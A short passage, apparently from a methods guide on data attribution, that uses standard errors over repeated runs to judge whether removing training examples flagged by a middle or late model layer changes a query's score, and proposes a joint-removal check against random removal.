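| The late layer's seven | 0.58 |
| The middle layer's seven | 0.52 |

If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two averages of five independent runs has a standard error of 0.04 × √(2/5), or about 0.025. The drop of 0.08 for the middle layer's examples is more than three times the standard error, while the drop of 0.02 for the late layer's is smaller than it. This is good evidence for the middle layer on this query. With only one run per condition, the standard error would be about 0.057, and the drop of 0.08 could easily be noise.

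If removing either group alone has no clear effect, the examples may still matter, because each group could make up for the loss of the other. The auditor can check by removing all 14 examples at once and comparing the result with the removal of 14 random ones. A clear drop would mean that the two layers had found different examples of the same influence, and that either list alone would miss part of it.
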